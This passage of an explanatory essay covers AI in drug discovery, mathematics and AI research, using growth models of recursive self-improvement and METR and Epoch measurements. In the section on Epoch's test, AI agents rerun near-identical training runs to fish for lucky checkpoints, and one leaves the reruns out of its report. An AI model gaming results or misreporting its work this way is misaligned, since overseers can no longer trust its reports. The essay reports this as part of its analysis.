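| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA decision expected in early 2027 | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds against a known target |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | First Phase 3 patient treated in September 2026 | Found the target and designed the molecule |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials under way | Optimised an antibody |

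Zasocitinib was effective in two Phase 3 trials, in which 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. But its discoverer, Nimbus, relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and the company's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can improve the biological idea because, according to a lead investigator, nobody had linked its target to fibrosis before. In a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. That is promising, but the trial was small and short. However quickly AI found the molecule, the Phase 3 trial still has to treat about 320 patients for a year each. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

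Other AI drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach wouldn't work well. These few cases show that AI has not removed the risk that the biological idea behind a drug is wrong, but since most drugs fail, they aren't evidence that AI drugs do worse than others.

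### Better tests or more tests?

Drug companies had a similar experience before AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that companies may have tested increasing numbers of candidates with tests that had become worse at predicting results in patients.

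In their model, every candidate has a score Y on a laboratory test and a true result R in patients. The correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity. A company accepts candidates whose score is at least y, and a candidate succeeds if its true result is at least r. The share of accepted candidates that succeed is

P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y).

Screening more candidates lets the company set a higher y. Suppose Y and R follow normal distributions and 1% of all candidates would work in patients. The formula then gives these success rates:

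| Correlation between test and patients | Accepting the top 1 in 10,000 | Accepting the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% |

If the test has a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 21% to 28%. Improving the correlation to 0.5 instead raises the success rate to 35% with no extra candidates. To reach 35% by screening alone, the company would need about 80 times as many candidates. If the test is nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.1, screening ten times as many candidates hardly helps.

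Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another example from Scannell and Bosley, one candidate in ten is good. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row, with correlations of 0.6 between all the measures, find one for every 70, because each test also rejects some good candidates.

This matters for AI because many models learn to predict the results of laboratory tests. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with a test, and the test has a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients. The predictions will typically have a correlation of about 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) with results in patients. Accepting the model's top 1 in 100,000 candidates gives a success rate of 22%, about the same as the laboratory test achieves with a tenth as many candidates. The model may still save a lot of money, since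 a prediction costs much less than a test, but it can't make up for the test's weak correlation with results in patients.

The argument's weak point is that companies rarely know these correlations, because they try only a few candidates in patients. Scannell and Bosley's model shows that falling validity could have cancelled out enormous gains in speed, but they only hypothesize that it did. They suggest that validity might fall because a laboratory model that predicts patients' results well soon leads to good drugs, after which companies move on to diseases for which they have only poor models.

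### Mathematics and computer science

Mathematicians don't have to wait for patients or cells. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks that every step follows from the ones before. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the company's AI agent AlphaEvolve helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve some previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős.

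This fits Jones's model, since nearly all the tasks in pure mathematics involve thinking and AI can take over most of them. Jones says a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in mathematics and software design, but the gain may be modest in drug development and particle physics.

Computers can also help check proofs that aren't written in a formal language. Google DeepMind describes Aletheia, a system in which one part writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and another checks them for flaws and sends flawed proofs back for revision. In February 2026, mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten unpublished research problems, and Aletheia solved six, the best result.

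Mathematics has its own bottleneck, however. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is interesting or that anyone understands why it is true. How much AI speeds up mathematics therefore depends on the goal. AI can do nearly all the work of settling open questions, but mathematicians still have to read and discuss the answers to understand them.

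In computer science, a program can often check whether an answer is good. AlphaEvolve writes many versions of an algorithm, keeps the ones that score best and uses them to produce the next generation. It can run unattended because a computer does the scoring. But when it searches for a new catalyst in the same way, a chemist still has to make and test the best candidates.

### Can AI find ways around the slow steps?

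Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that slow steps will limit AI at first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes considering the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a task and over what period. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory short of data may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex to predict, rules and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

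Most of these limits can loosen over time. An AI might develop a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. In Jones's terms, the AI would change which tasks a project needs instead of only doing the existing tasks faster.

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often new tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow one another and each takes time.

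He argues that biology is short of talent more than of experiments, mainly because the same few people often make several of these discoveries and many could have come earlier. For example, scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. This evidence is suggestive, but ideas usually look more obvious in hindsight. Scientists also spent some of those years on experiments to learn what CRISPR does in bacteria, and a cleverer scientist could have shortened that work only partly.

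Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But a smaller trial isn't shorter if each patient must take the drug for a year, as in the rentosertib trial. AI also has to find drugs with larger effects before any trial can shrink.

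Amodei and Jones disagree less than they seem to. In Jones's model, progress can become ten times as fast if AI takes over slightly more than half of today's human tasks and does all its work infinitely well. Amodei assumes an AI that can do even more: design experiments, control laboratory robots, instruct people and invent new methods. Whether this happens depends mainly on how much physical work robots can take over, or how many people follow the AI's instructions, and on whether new tests predict patients' results better than the old ones. If Scannell and Bosley are right, better tests could bring very large gains. The Phase 2 results so far, which come mostly from drugs designed with much older AI, don't show that AI has found such tests yet.

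### More ideas than laboratories can test

Google DeepMind expects a growing shortage of capacity to test new ideas. Its essay calls AI agents "conjecture machines" because they make ideas easy to produce, while testing stays slow and expensive. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need, and a separate survey by Codreanu and colleagues also found growing backlogs. The essay recommends that governments invest in public laboratories where outside researchers can rent time, and build automated laboratories for many groups to share. The US National Science Foundation has already put $100 million towards a network of such automated laboratories. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory in London's Francis Crick Institute and pays independent scientists to test ideas that its agents helped to produce.

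The shortage is less serious when scientists or AI are better at telling which ideas are worth testing. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month, and AI raises its supply from 10 ideas a month to 100, of which 5 are right. If the laboratory picks at random, it confirms one idea every two months on average, and doubling its testing capacity raises that to one a month. If the AI's ranking puts half of the right ideas in the top ten, the laboratory confirms an average of 2.5 a month without any new equipment.

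A good ranking can therefore help more than a new laboratory, but researchers need experiments to find out whether the ranking is good. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggests that they can check this with little extra work by testing two or three low-ranked candidates along with the top-ranked ones and comparing the success rates over many screens. If the low-ranked candidates do just as well, the ranking isn't helping, and the laboratory can gain only from more tests or better ideas.

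## How does this differ from AI improving AI?

When a laboratory uses AI to find a better catalyst, the AI itself doesn't improve, so the next search starts with the same tool. An AI company that uses AI to find a better way of training AI then has a better tool for its next search. This feedback can turn a temporary boost into progress that keeps accelerating.

### A tool from outside

Economists often write progress in a field as

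growth of Z = c × E^a × Z^(−β).

Z is the level the field has reached, such as the yield of wheat or the efficiency of solar cells. E is research effort, which includes both researchers and the tools that make them more productive. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, c sets the scale, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a = 1 and β = 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps Z growing at a constant rate. With a = 1 and β = 3, maintaining the same growth rate after Z doubles takes eight times the effort.

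Suppose effort in a field grows by 6% a year, with a = 1 and β = 3. Z then grows by 2% a year, because 2% more Z makes ideas about 6% harder to find, and the extra effort just makes up for this. Now a new AI tool doubles research effort overnight:

| Years after the doubling | Growth of Z | Z compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% a year | the same |
| 10 | 2.8% a year | 13% higher |
| 20 | 2.4% a year | 19% higher |
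| 40 | 2.1% a year | 24% higher |
| In the long run | 2.0% a year | 26% higher |

Growth doubles at first, but the field then reaches the harder ideas sooner, and growth falls back to 2%. The level of Z remains higher. If effort rises once by a factor m, Z ends up m^(a/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been, which here is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.

AI tools improve more than once. If better models added another 6% to effort every year, Z would grow by about 4% a year instead of 2%. But the faster growth would last only as long as the models kept improving, and wheat breeders' discoveries don't improve the models.

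### A tool that improves itself

In AI research, Z is the quality of the AI software itself. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, so that effort rises in proportion to Z. Replacing E with Z and absorbing the constants into c gives

growth of Z = c × Z^(a − β).

If a is greater than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If a is smaller, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and growth fades. Each doubling of Z takes 2^(β − a) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and a is 1, the next ones go like this:

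| | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 2.8 years |
| β = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| β = 1.5 | 17 months | 4 years | 11 years |

With the β of 3 from the wheat example, the fifth doubling would take 256 years. With a β of 0.5, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. That can't happen, so something outside the equation would have to stop the doubling.

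Codreanu and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as a stage at which AI models can design, code or even train their own successors. This is not enough for an explosion, because the equation implies that if β is greater than a, progress would keep slowing even if AI did every task in AI research.

The ratio a/β is therefore the number to look for. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls it r and gives a common way to estimate it:

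r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

The research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, or roughly four doublings, while chip density doubled some 20 times, so r is about 5 for computer chips. In the wheat example, r is one third. Davidson wants the companies to publish the data that would settle whether r is above 1 for AI software, the point at which a loop would accelerate.

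### Computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and this takes computing power that better software doesn't create. Suppose effort depends equally on labour L and on the computing power C available for experiments:

E = √(L × C).

If AI does all the labour, L rises with Z. But if computing power, C, stays fixed, effort rises only with the square root of Z, so the loop accelerates only if a/2 is greater than β. With a = 1 and β = 0.7, the loop would slow down if computing power stayed fixed, but accelerate if it grew along with labour.

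In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses the same rule to estimate how much faster researchers must work for AI to progress twice as fast. Cotra works at the evaluation organisation METR but gives a personal view. AI improves because companies train models with more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of that power. If the two used to contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, the algorithms have to improve three times as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows for two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra estimates about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff at Anthropic have informally reported about 12 times.

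Speeding up researchers tenfold only doubles the pace of progress, and the gain could be smaller still. Under the square-root rule, more labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. But if labour and computing power are poor substitutes, as in Benjamin Jones's task model, there is a limit to how much progress can speed up, however much labour is added. Davidson thinks computing power might limit progress to several times today's pace.

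Some algorithms also help large models much more than small ones. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones 4 times as efficient. A company that found this design would measure the larger gain only if it then built much bigger computers.

Past estimates of r may therefore be too high for a loop with fixed computing power. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well, which suggests a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. But at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old algorithms would need only 2.5 times as many operations to match the new ones. Using the smaller gain lowers the estimated progress on a logarithmic scale, and therefore r, by about a quarter. Davidson expects the real correction to be small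 because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their computing power grows little in that time.

Time also limits how fast AI can improve AI. A small test run may finish in hours, but training a full-sized model can take months. If an idea works only at full size, testing it means waiting for the full training run, however clever the AI is, much as a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

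### Feedback, testing, checking and data

| | AI in other sciences | AI in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A better battery leaves the AI unchanged | A better training method goes into the next model |
| Where tests happen | Laboratories, clinics, fields, sometimes a computer | Data centres |
| Time to check an idea | Seconds for a formal proof, years for a drug | Minutes for code, hours or days for a small model, months for a large one |
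| Data | Measurements that someone has to make | Text, code, and answers that models produce and computers check |

Most AI research happens on computers, which makes it unusually easy to automate. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of this research is software engineering, such as making complex programs faster and building experiments for training models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tests agents on a task of this kind, in which they train a small language model to a set accuracy in as few steps as possible. The baseline needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. Agents can try an idea, see how many steps it takes and try another without asking anyone.

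Mathematics and much of computer science, like AI research, allow fast checks on a computer. AI research differs in that its results can improve the AI doing the research. A proof about prime numbers can be as quick to check as a new training technique, but it usually doesn't improve the AI that found it.

AI research differs from fields such as biology in how training data can be produced. An AI company can have a model solve thousands of programming problems, keep the solutions that pass the tests, and train the next model on them, but it can't produce measurements of living cells this way. The method works only where a computer can check whether an answer is good, which isn't true of all AI research. For example, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

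### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

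AI agents can therefore do much of the programming in AI research. But a constant doubling time is consistent with steady exponential growth. If AI were driving its own improvement as the second equation describes, with a greater than β, the doubling time should keep shrinking. Even then, the time horizon would be only a rough guide, since nobody knows whether an AI that can do a two-day task adds twice as much to research as one that can do a one-day task.

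The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI can't tell which experiments are worth running, the research still needs people, and research effort grows more slowly than Z.

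AI progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to any loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. The best explanation for all three was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new type of model can cause this kind of acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to inventing it.

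### Can AI invent a training method?

A more direct test is to ask an AI for the kind of idea that AI researchers publish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, run by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. Epoch gave two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing method for post-training and asked them to invent a better one. Post-training is the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Each agent had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

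On a generous reading, Sol's method reached 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left the reruns out of its report. If an AI did this while improving itself, it would build on its own inflated results and soon add useless methods to its successors. People could prevent this by checking everything, but the pace of improvement would then depend on them.

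Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. So the agents had trouble making a known idea work, in addition to the difficulty of coming up with it.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had more success with a narrower approach. LLMs proposed ideas, a program turned them into code and ran the experiments in parallel, and the results determined which ideas to develop further. This search found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for GRPO, a standard method. The result is consistent with Epoch's, since beating a standard method by trying many variations is easier than matching a new human invention that itself beats strong methods. Companies can gain a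 lot from such searches, but it is unclear whether the gains would continue after the search has tried the variations that LLMs readily propose.

Epoch's test covers one invention and only a few models, and better models have since replaced all of them. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have, and they plan to repeat the test.

### Is AI research already going faster?

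METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out how much AI speeds up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a combined index of many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

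The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

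If the estimate is right, AI is already raising effort in AI research by a lot. But one year of faster progress doesn't establish an accelerating loop, because a one-time rise in effort also doubles growth for a while, as in the wheat example. We could tell the two apart only later, since progress would slow down again after a one-time rise as ideas got harder to find, but would keep speeding up in a strong loop.

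Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the evidence suggests that the first stage is much stronger than expected, because research labour grew a lot while the models improved by only about two years' worth of earlier progress. The evidence is weaker on whether labour can replace computing power. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps, but labour could still stop helping at some higher level. Davidson concludes that the evidence moderately favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

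Nobody has yet seen the loop run on fixed computing power, either. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. METR saw no clear bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but a company that quadruples its spending every year may avoid a shortage of computing power that would stop it if its spending stayed constant.

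### The fall in pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes largely from the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it learns to answer questions. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Overfeed.news reports in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) that the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the model's typical probability for the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 47%.

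In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

This is the sharpest acceleration in these data, but it is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which the loss doesn't measure. Because the loss changed so little over that period, its later fall looks steeper. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces, and the figures may not correct for this.

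Other measures suggest that the loss captures only part of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models that anyone can download and found that capability rose even among models with the same loss, about half as fast as among the best open models. Two broad indices of capability also don't show the sudden change that the loss does. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference, that models vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

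The record gives only losses and dates, so even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show how much came from AI rather than from larger models, more data or good ideas from OpenAI's staff. Pachocki writes that a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so in OpenAI's view AI's most important contributions may be still to come.

### Slow links through chips and energy

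Other sciences affect AI, but slowly. Agrawal and colleagues name computing power and energy as bottlenecks for larger AI models, and both depend on physics, materials science and engineering. AI that helps a chip designer eventually gives AI developers more computing power, which they use to build better AI.

The speed of this loop depends mostly on factories. Suppose engineers need 18 months to design a chip, and manufacturers need another 24 to make it, test it and install it in data centres. AI that makes the design work ten times as fast shortens the whole cycle from 42 months to about 26, making it only 1.6 times as fast. In those 26 months, an AI company could try thousands of changes to its software. If chip research still has an r near 5, the loop through chips could eventually be very strong, because each increase in effort would bring a large improvement. But a few cycles would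 take years.

Energy research is slower still. A better material for solar cells has to survive years of sun and rain, and then companies have to build the factories and power lines. In the meantime, AI can help more by getting more out of existing chips and power plants. Software that makes a chip run a model faster needs no new factory, so it is part of the fast loop in which AI improves AI.

These links could determine how far the fast loop gets. If computing power limits it, further progress has to wait for more chips and electricity. According to Epoch AI, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. That is fast for any industry, but the growth comes more from spending and construction than from AI designing its own hardware.

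### What would this do to economic growth?

Economists' estimates differ widely, and much of the disagreement is about which equation applies. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that over ten years AI would raise total factor productivity, or output for given amounts of labour and capital, by a total of at most 0.55%, and GDP by a total of at most 0.90%. That would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to GDP growth.

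Acemoglu looks at AI doing tasks that produce goods and services. The productivity gain is then roughly the share of costs that AI affects, multiplied by the percentage saved. If AI affected 5% of all costs and reduced those costs by 10%, productivity would rise by 0.5%. He leaves out changes to science because he thinks large-scale advances of this kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame".

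Acemoglu's limit for productivity leaves out science, which makes a large difference. In the wheat example, doubling research effort put Z 13% higher after ten years, more than 20 times his limit. AI is unlikely to double research effort in the whole economy so soon, and new ideas take years to reach factories and hospitals. Even so, the gap is too large for his number to serve as an estimate of what AI in science will do.

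In 2024, the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones of the task model) considered the opposite case, in which AI replaces researchers as well as helping them. Growth might then reach, say, 10% a year, so the economy would double every seven years instead of every 35. This was a thought experiment about how much risk such growth would be worth, not a forecast.

He is much more cautious in his more recent work. As Agrawal and colleagues report, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model in which machines gradually take over more tasks. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40, which is about 0.2 extra percentage points of growth a year in the first 20 years and 0.7 in the next 20. As in Benjamin Jones's model, the slowest tasks hold back the rest, and here those are the tasks that people still do. Charles Jones also calculates that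 even infinitely good automation of all cognitive work, which is about a third of GDP, would raise output by only half, because the other two-thirds would still limit it (1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5).

A model fitted to past automation is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI and robots also took over the slow tasks. Agrawal and colleagues would call even a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational, since even small lasting increases have been hard to achieve.

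Growth could also rise without AI improving itself. Codreanu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Besiroglu and colleagues for the idea that helping scientists use more computing power may be enough. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 2% a year and the computing power they use grows by 12%. If computing accounts for a tenth of research effort, effort grows by 3% a year (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12%). If AI raises computing's share to four-tenths, effort grows by 6% a year. With a = 1 and β = 3, progress then doubles from 1% to 2% a year, and the gain lasts as long as computing keeps growing faster than the number of researchers. This also creates a feedback loop, because a richer economy can buy more computers for its scientists, but the pace of investment limits how fast the loop can run.
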